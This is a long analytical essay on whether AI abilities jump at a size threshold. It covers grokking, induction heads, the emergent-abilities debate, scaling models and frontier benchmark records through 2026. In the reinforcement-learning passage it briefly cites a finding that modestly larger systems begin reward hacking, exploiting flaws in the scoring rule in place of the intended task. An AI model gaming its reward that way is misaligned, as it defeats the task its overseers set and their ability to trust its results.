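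It is also unclear how much a model's ability depends on its resemblance to the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared models trained to be worse at predicting brain activity with models trained to keep their alignment with it. With BERT, an older language model, and scans of people reading *Harry Potter*, alignment fell significantly for six participants, but the two models did not differ significantly in their ability to predict words. So a model can lose much of its resemblance to the brain and still predict words about as well, though its other abilities could suffer.

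All these studies compare a finished model with an adult human brain, but the mimicry premise is about growth. Some overlap is expected, since the models learned from language that human brains produced. To support the premise, researchers would have to find something that changed when ape brains became human ones, and show that it changes in the same way when a network gets larger.

### A workspace inside a language model

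The most striking claim so far that machines resemble brains comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of its own Claude models. They began with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that mostly work separately and unconsciously. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read.

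For a counterpart, they searched for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would alter the model's chances of producing each word, immediately or later on, and averaged the results over a thousand texts to remove effects that occur only in one context. They call what remains the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity, but it held the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning as well as the words the model might say.

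In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the currency before the euro. But it kept writing in Spanish, because ordinary fluency doesn't pass through the J-space. According to a summary by Anthropic, when the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still converse normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

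Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, examined the results at Anthropic's invitation, or at least in close contact with its team. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark. They are especially interested that the workspace emerged from training without anyone designing it, and suggest that brains and machines may have converged on the same solution for flexible thought. They also list differences. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops of neurons that feed back on one another, while the network passes information forward through its layers and loops back only through the words it has already produced. Claude also has no body, and a conversation leaves its long-term connections unchanged.

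Another difference concerns ignition, a real threshold in brain activity. When people see a faint image, the activity either dies away quickly or suddenly spreads and sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache initially found no full demonstration of this in Claude, and proposed showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly. In later analyses, Gurnee's team gave the model ambiguous evidence. The early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space quickly settled on one interpretation, which looks somewhat like ignition. This threshold determines whether a single thought enters the workspace, though, and does not depend on the size of the brain or the network.

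The parallel has an obvious weakness as support for the argument from brain size, since Dehaene and Naccache think other animals have a workspace too. If chimpanzees have one, it cannot be what separates us from them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the human workspace evolved a kind of symbolic language of thought, in which ideas are either present or absent and combine into complex structures, and this might be the difference. Activity in the J-space is unusually "spiky", with a few strong values among many weak ones, as one would expect of a system that imitates discrete symbols. This likeness would be much more relevant, but so far it is only a suggestion. The two neuroscientists have a stake in their theory and Anthropic has a stake in its product, so it would help if researchers with neither stake tested the idea on models of many sizes.

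### What machines may still lack

Many AI researchers think current systems lack something that brains have, though they disagree about what it is. The most common answer is continual learning. The connections in a person's brain change with experience, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model retains nothing from a conversation unless someone stores the text and includes it in a later input.

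Another is the ability to learn from little experience. Transformer's reporter passed a driving test after 50 hours of practice, while the system that drives Waymo's robot taxis has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is over six million hours, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because a learner driver has already spent 16 years finding out how objects move and what pedestrians do. Adam Marblestone, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

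Before he left Meta, Yann LeCun told an interviewer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He wants to build systems that form an abstract model of the physical world and use it to predict the results of their actions. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on learning by trial and error, has raised more than a billion dollars for a company that will train machines without any human data. If he succeeds, the most capable systems will no longer imitate human output, and the mimicry premise will have to rest on structure or computing power alone.

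Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, believes that fixed parameters prevent language models from having truly new ideas. His company's system, which combines a language model with explicit symbolic reasoning, designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. But scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, and when the reporter and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something that looked similar to them. Such examples cannot show that an ingredient is missing if a system without that ingredient does as well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still needed.

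Proponents of the critical mass argument can accept that machines lack something humans have. If Anyone Builds It suggests that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that something may "click" once developers fix these problems. This is a coherent account of how a sudden change could happen, but it depends on machines differing from brains in an important way. Growth in brain size is then no guide to when the change will happen, because it would be triggered by a discovery rather than by an increase in scale.

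Size could still affect how large the jump is. If someone worked out how to let a model keep learning, the same method might do little for a small network and a great deal for one already trained on most of what people have written. Researchers usually try new methods on small models first because it is cheaper. Those trials would help researchers predict the effect on the largest systems if the benefit grew steadily with size, but not if it appeared only above a certain size.

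## Sudden skills in neural network experiments, and how they are measured

Researchers can train hundreds of neural networks that differ in only one respect and record when each gains a skill, whereas they can't rerun human evolution with brains of different sizes. These experiments test for capability thresholds directly in machines, so they don't depend on the mimicry premise. In some, researchers track one network through training to find when its behaviour changes. In others, they compare trained networks of different sizes. The critical mass argument is mostly about size, but single training runs are easier to analyse and have produced the clearest jumps in skill.

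### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained networks with about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic with remainders, which works like a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One table covered division in a similar system of 97 numbers. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the examples. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

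The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of its parameters. On the half it had not been trained on, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and was almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, each percentage point less data raised the typical time to learn the rule by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 per cent to 25 would make learning take roughly five to eight times as long. The network never found the rule for one of the more complicated formulas in the time allowed, even when it saw 95 per cent of the table.

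*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network. The network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around to zero at 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these quickly, but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

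They examined the parameters and found that the network had turned addition into rotation. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers meant adding their angles. It then compared the sum of *a* and *b* with every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle that corresponds to one unit. This equals 1, its maximum, when *c* is correct, but with any single value of *w*, some wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network used five values of *w* and added the results, which all peak together only at the right answer.

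Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was in place at each stage. They kept only the five waves in the network's output to see how well the method worked by itself, and removed only those waves to see how much the network still relied on memory.

| Passes through the training data | Performance on unseen sums | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | It memorised the training sums |
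| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | The rotation method grew and gradually took over from memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Suddenly became almost perfect | The remains of the memorised answers disappeared |

Weight decay finally removed the memorised answers. This common training rule steadily shrinks every parameter, so that only the useful ones stay large, and it favoured the rotation method because that method needs smaller parameters than a memorised list of sums. During the long middle phase, the rotation method was already forming, but what remained of the memorised answers still interfered on unseen sums. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, although Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their most extreme example.

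This is good evidence that an abrupt change in what a network can do may have a gradual cause. It is less useful for advance warning. Nanda and colleagues learned which five waves to track by studying the finished network, and they write that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Someone watching this network in its middle phase would not have known what to measure, whereas Fermi knew which ratio to plot while his pile was still being built.

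The delay also does not occur in all training. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, performance on seen and unseen sums improved together, though still sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explained how the waves arise from random starting parameters through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training favours components that happened to start out well placed.

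### Induction heads

The best-studied phase change in language models occurs in transformers, the type of network behind most current systems. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads look back at earlier tokens for useful information. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and watched for one type of attention head, the induction head.

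An induction head continues patterns from earlier in a text. If token B followed token A before, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. For example, after "Dursleys" appears in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model gives "leys" a higher probability the next time it reaches "Durs". The head does this for any A and B, including random tokens, so it has learned a procedure rather than a list of phrases. This procedure can also cause errors. After two mentions of Mrs Dursley, the models became worse at predicting the first mention of Mrs Potter.

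Olsson and colleagues measured how much the models learned from the text in front of them by comparing their prediction errors at the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, the error at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. The models then typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th token, up from at most 1.16 times. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the otherwise smooth curve of overall training error showed a small bump.

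Each induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses that record to find the right place. A one-layer network can't contain both heads because they must be in different layers, and the one-layer models never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that every head could use information about the previous token directly, one-layer models showed the jump and deeper ones showed it earlier. In the simplest small models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the ability to learn from context.

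The evidence for large models is only correlational, and some of it comes from as few as 15 snapshots of a training run. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that another change, such as learning to pass information between layers, might have caused both the heads and the improvement.

The most important result for the critical mass argument is that the jump came at about the same point in training, and reached about the same height, in models of many sizes. A model needed at least two layers, but adding parameters beyond that did not cause the jump. In the large models, it was over after 1 or 2 per cent of training. Its timing depends partly on the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows for a simplified task that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length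 makes it take about four times as long.

### Later work on phase changes in training

The networks in these early experiments were tiny by current standards, and grokking needed thousands of passes through the same few examples, whereas developers usually show a language model most of its text only a few times. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) therefore studied networks that saw each example once. These networks could not memorise the examples first, and at first they did badly on old and new examples alike. They gradually built up "quiet" internal features that did little for their scores, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. So a hidden build-up followed by a jump does not require a memorising phase.

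The scale of a graph can exaggerate a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) points out that most earlier studies found their transitions only after putting compute or training steps on a logarithmic scale. If a skill improves steadily throughout the second half of a run of 100,000 steps, the improvement fills half the width of a linear graph, but only 6 per cent of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. In the grokking run of Power and colleagues, for example, the rise from guessing to near-perfect accuracy could have taken up to nine-tenths of the million steps. The network of Nanda and colleagues changed faster, in about a ninth of its run. The 2025 study looks for transitions in small language models on a linear scale, and proposes the coherence of their words as an order parameter.

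*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes other experiments in which transformers were trained from scratch on questions that take more than one step, such as where a book's author was born. The transformers memorised facts quickly and later learned to combine them in ways similar to their training examples. Combining facts in less familiar ways took longer still, and the second step often remained a bottleneck. This makes the sudden appearance of "reasoning" look more like several separate transitions.

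An average over all of a model's predictions can hide such changes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that researchers found hidden breakthroughs when they split a language model's training error by groups of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, says that behaviour and internal structure need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. It uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, including gradual ones, so a claim that a model went through a phase transition may be much weaker than a physicist would assume.

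Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that write out their reasoning. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tracked this kind of training on programming, mathematics and logic problems, and identified stages of learning from changes in accuracy and in the amount of written reasoning. After training, the models performed as well even when the researchers removed the written reasoning, which suggests that it had supported learning but was no longer needed. Stages can follow one another smoothly, so finding them is not evidence of a threshold.

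Older reinforcement learning research offers sharper examples. Nanda and colleagues mention a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and picked up many human chess concepts between its 10,000th and 30,000th training steps. They also cite a finding that 30 per cent more parameters could be enough to make a system start reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. Together with the humanoid that vaulted a wall only when its network was deep enough, these cases suggest that reinforcement learning can bring abrupt changes. But they all come from games or simulations, and it is hard to say how far they apply to a language model that already has most of its skills before reinforcement learning begins.

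### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Comparing models of different sizes tests the critical mass argument more directly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They described the pattern as a phase transition and cited Anderson's "More Is Different".

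The table gives some of their examples, with the smallest model in each case that had the ability and its training compute in operations.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
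| Benefiting from written steps in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Recognising the sense of a word from its context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row gives the strongest support to people who expect surprises. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test at any size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame and proposed changes to it. Google's PaLM later passed without those changes at 540 billion parameters, after its 62-billion-parameter version had failed. It was therefore a mistake to take the earlier failures as proof that scale was not enough.

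However, the same ability could appear at different sizes in different models. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not, perhaps because of better data or small differences in design. At first, training a model to follow written instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon obtained similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and a new training method let one with 1.3 billion beat much larger models in human ratings. The critical mass of uranium also depends on its shape and surroundings, but physicists can calculate by how much. Wei and colleagues had no theory that allowed a similar calculation, and wrote that there were few convincing explanations of why the abilities appeared at the sizes they did.

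The gaps in size between models were also very wide. The GPT-3 models that other researchers could test in 2023 had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so an ability that rose gradually between those two sizes would still look like a jump.

### How the scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known challenge to Wei and colleagues is the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, while the models themselves improved smoothly.

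They start by observing that a model's average error per token falls steadily as the model grows. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a correct answer needs *L* tokens in a row, the whole answer is right with a probability of about *p*^*L*. The same applies to steps in an argument. The table applies this to a 20-step answer in which every step has to be right.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
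|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The same improvement would raise the average number of correct steps from 16 to 19.8 and the share of fully correct answers from 1 to 82 per cent. The first change looks like a good model getting slightly better, while the second looks like a new ability.

The apparent threshold depends on the length of the task. A model has an even chance of completing 20 steps when its accuracy on each is about 96.6 per cent, but for 100 steps it needs about 99.3 per cent. The formula assumes that one error does not make another more likely, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. It also leaves out a model's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes.

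"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in skill come from how the skill is measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy jumped as the models got larger when only complete answers counted, but the improvement was smooth when measured by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance at complete answers. A short test easily misses such weak performance. A model that is right once in a thousand times has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but would get around ten right out of 10,000.

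Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed abilities. More than 92 per cent of the abilities claimed on BIG-Bench had appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right multiple-choice option the highest probability. Under the second rule, a small change in probabilities can raise the score on a question from 0 to 1. This happens, for example, if the right option rises from 25 to 27 per cent while the most probable wrong option falls from 27 to 25. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image-processing networks show "emergent abilities" by scoring them with harsher rules.

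Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching could hide steady improvement, and found that the models' errors fell on six of the BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, since they could not use it to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

In an article about the work, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". That conclusion is too strong, because a smooth measure is useful for forecasting if people know beforehand which task matters and how accurate each step has to be, and nobody has such a measure for general intelligence. An all-or-nothing score is also often appropriate, since a proof with one false step is not a proof and a program with one serious bug may be useless. Schaeffer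 and colleagues explain why the jump happens in such cases and show that it needs no sudden change inside the model, but someone who only cares about finished proofs will still see it.

### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Critics replied that the smoother measures might not capture the skill being tested. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. Token edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones, and was not closely related to the number of words the models got right. An answer can share most of its letters with the correct word without being any closer to solving the puzzle.

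*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps under continuous measures too. It plots performance on two collections of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, against a model's error on its training text. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell below a certain value, and then improved. The pattern was the same for the number of correct answers, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to remove a jump.

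A model's Brier score can improve before the model has learned anything about the questions. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct a quarter of the time. A model that always picks option A with complete certainty has an average score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option a 25 per cent probability scores 0.75. The second model is not overconfident, but it is still guessing. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore not show that a model was gradually learning to answer the questions.

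A loss threshold of this sort would be a real capability threshold, but in training error, not in parameter count. That could help explain why model size predicts so poorly when a skill will appear, since better data or longer training can bring a small model to the same error as a large one. However, the model may gain only a modest ability at the threshold. On the English exam questions, the jump seems to come largely from learning to answer multiple-choice questions with one of the four letters, and a model might know a good deal of history and chemistry before it can do that.

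Some thresholds come from the structure of the network and appear under any scoring rule. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result refutes the claim that every jump comes from the measure, but each level of difficulty has its own minimum, so adding layers brings a series of separate gains.

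Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that both camps overlooked the role of chance. A network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples are usually random, set by a number called a seed. Researchers who compare network sizes normally train one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

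At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. Suppose, to simplify, that every network scores either 0 or 100, and that the chance of scoring 100 at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score then rises by 20 points with each increase in size. But someone who trains only one network at each size will see a jump from 0 to 100 at a size that depends on luck, and might see a larger network do worse than a smaller one.

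Zhao and colleagues also found a sharp threshold at a much smaller size. No network with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers, and when they varied the width instead, the first successes came with two attention heads per layer. Above this minimum, success was possible but not yet usual, and the most common result jumped only at a larger size. So a single series of models may improve suddenly at a size where nothing special happens, without showing the size at which the ability first became possible.

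The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous measures of error, and they also appeared in real language models. The researchers took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer at random, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the format, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored about 25 per cent or higher. Resetting part of a finished model is only a rough substitute for training a new one, and these models are very small, so frontier models may behave differently. But a company that trains its largest model only once cannot easily tell whether a new skill came from a lucky run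 or from crossing a threshold.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview of the dispute, describes a larger study of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. However, the models differed in design and training data. If each family jumped at a different size, pooling them would make the jumps look like a gradual rise.

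### Many small thresholds and a smooth total

Sudden gains in single skills are compatible with smooth progress overall. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that a network learns in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Quanta vary widely in how often they are useful. If a network learns the most useful ones first, and usefulness declines in a regular way from one quantum to the next, its total error falls smoothly.

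Suppose every example needs exactly one skill. The second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. The table shows how many examples a network would still get wrong after learning a given number of skills.

| Skills learned | Examples still wrong | Examples that need the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
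| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

The model learns each of these skills suddenly, but after the first few, the individual jumps are too small to see in the overall error. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the error to about a tenth, a regular decline like the one researchers find when they train larger models. A smooth curve for overall error is therefore no evidence that a model's separate skills improve smoothly, and finding a hundred small jumps is no evidence that a single large jump occurs.

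*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tested the idea on an artificial dataset and used the idea to list many skills in a small language model. It acknowledges that most abilities of language models seem to improve gradually, and that assuming a smooth process from the start might be simpler than supposing that most tasks depend on many hidden pieces. Its scaling model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of skills, but in practice developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

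*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this account with a "Domino" model. The two differ on how quickly error falls as the number of parameters or training steps grows. In the case the paper examines, the Domino model predicts that error falls at the same rate with parameters as with training steps. This fits published results somewhat better, but neither model matches the data in every case. The general idea that many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve is more certain than any particular version of it.

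### When small thresholds could add up to a large one

Many small thresholds would add up to a large one only if many of them fell at nearly the same scale. If 1,000 skills had thresholds spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of training compute, each doubling of compute would add about 60 skills. Some doublings would add a few more and others a few fewer, but there would be no critical mass.

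The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed seem to bunch together in training compute, but this probably reflects developers' budgets more than the nature of intelligence. The list gives a specific compute figure for 22 entries, and 15 of these lie between 1.3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations, less than a factor of four apart. A proponent of a threshold could take this as a sign that something important happens in that range. However, researchers could only find abilities at the sizes that developers had built, and in the early 2020s many of the biggest models used about that much compute. Ten of the 15 entries come from the largest model in its family, and three are versions of the same set of exam questions.

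Thresholds could also coincide because many skills depend on one missing ability. Suppose each of the 1,000 skills is useless without the same further ability, such as keeping track of a long task. If that ability arrives when 600 of the skills are in place, all 600 become usable at once. The jump is bigger if the ability arrives later, when more skills are in place. This is the most plausible way to get from small thresholds to something like a critical mass, and it resembles the suggestion that AI may "click" once developers solve the problem of memory.

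Experiments show that such dependence exists on a small scale. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen parts of a network's activity fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces an induction head and causes the abrupt change. Olsson and colleagues had earlier built information about previous tokens into the network's design, and the jump came sooner. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work in which language models learned simple tasks before the tasks that combine them, and other work in which broad training gave a network what it needed to learn a narrow skill.

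Induction heads are also the closest known thing to a single missing part that many skills depend on, since learning from context helps with a great many tasks. Yet they appeared early in training in models of every size with at least two layers. Those experiments give no evidence that a second part of similar importance appears at some larger scale, though they could hardly have found one that forms only in much bigger models.

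A jump could also occur without any single missing part, if skills have to be linked before they become useful. In the random graph, a cluster that spans the network forms once each node has more than one link on average. If a task needs two pieces of knowledge, and a system can combine them only when both belong to that cluster, the share of such tasks it can do rises from about 3 per cent at an average of 1.1 links to 34 per cent at 1.5 and 63 per cent at 2. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies this mathematics to transformers trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. To make the same case for a frontier model, a proponent would have to define a link between two of its skills and show that the number of links per skill grows with the model's size.

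## The record of frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2026

A critical mass would matter most in the large systems that companies release. To test the argument, we need to know whether any of these systems jumped ahead of the earlier trend and, if so, whether size was the cause. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, there has been one fairly clear speed-up in progress and several sudden gains on single benchmarks, but size explains little of either.

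### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models soon answer nearly everything on an old test and at first almost nothing on a new one. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gets round this by stitching together about 40 benchmarks, a method that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* introduced. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. In the basic version of the method, a model with ability *C* has an expected score of

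1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The table shows some of the models that set a new record on the index. The figures come from Epoch AI, except those in the last row.

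| Release | Model | Index | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 |
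| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 2 |

Two unusually large gains came one after the other in late 2024, and no later record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Since September 2024 the top score has risen almost linearly, by about 14 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score gives 165 for September 2026, within a point or two of Astra's score.

The scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI revises its data or method. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition, and another Epoch AI page lists Astra at 167. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change meant to improve estimates of uncertainty. That uncertainty is much larger than the revisions. The 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, so the index could not reliably detect a jump of two or three points.

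The formula could also miss a large jump in one field, because it assumes that a single number drives every score, whereas real models are better at some things than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, against 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but gets 167 for software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a different index, found that with Astra the rate of hallucination (giving a false answer instead of admitting ignorance) fell from 92 to 51 per cent, while accuracy rose only modestly.

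*General capability*, a forum post about how to measure AI progress, objects that the spacing of the index comes from modelling assumptions. As with IQ, the step from 130 to 140 may not be the same increase in ability as the step from 150 to 160. The post adds that benchmarks depend heavily on the models themselves. If people keep writing tests that the latest models can almost pass, the index partly reflects their choice of tests. These are good reasons not to read much into the straightness of the line, but they don't explain away the gains of late 2024, which were far larger than those just before and after on the same scale.

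### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability in hours of human work instead of points. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 50 per cent.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours. Globaia puts the latest value at roughly 17 hours, up from 2 seconds in 2019.

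The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of the rate differ. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, within months of the change in Epoch's own index.

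METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. At a doubling time of four months, the trend would rise from 16 hours to 64 in eight months, and METR could hardly use its current tasks to distinguish a 64-hour model from a 1,000-hour one. The measurements are therefore good evidence that there was no dramatic jump before the spring of 2026, but almost no evidence about the period since.

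### Sudden rises on single benchmarks

Scores on single benchmarks look much less smooth. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10 per cent in early 2026, but GPT-5.5 reached about 75 per cent and Fable 5 88 per cent. In September Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

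Part of the comparison is unreliable because Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. It published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. But the corrections cannot account for a rise from solving under 10 per cent of the problems to solving almost all of them.

A steady rise in ability can produce a rapid rise in a benchmark score. Under the formula for the index, the score on a benchmark with a steepness *a* of 0.4 goes from 10 to 90 per cent as ability rises by 11 points, which takes a little over nine months at 14 points a year. The last column of the table uses that steepness and a difficulty of 156.

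| Model | Index | Tier 4 score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | below 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 97.6% | 98% |

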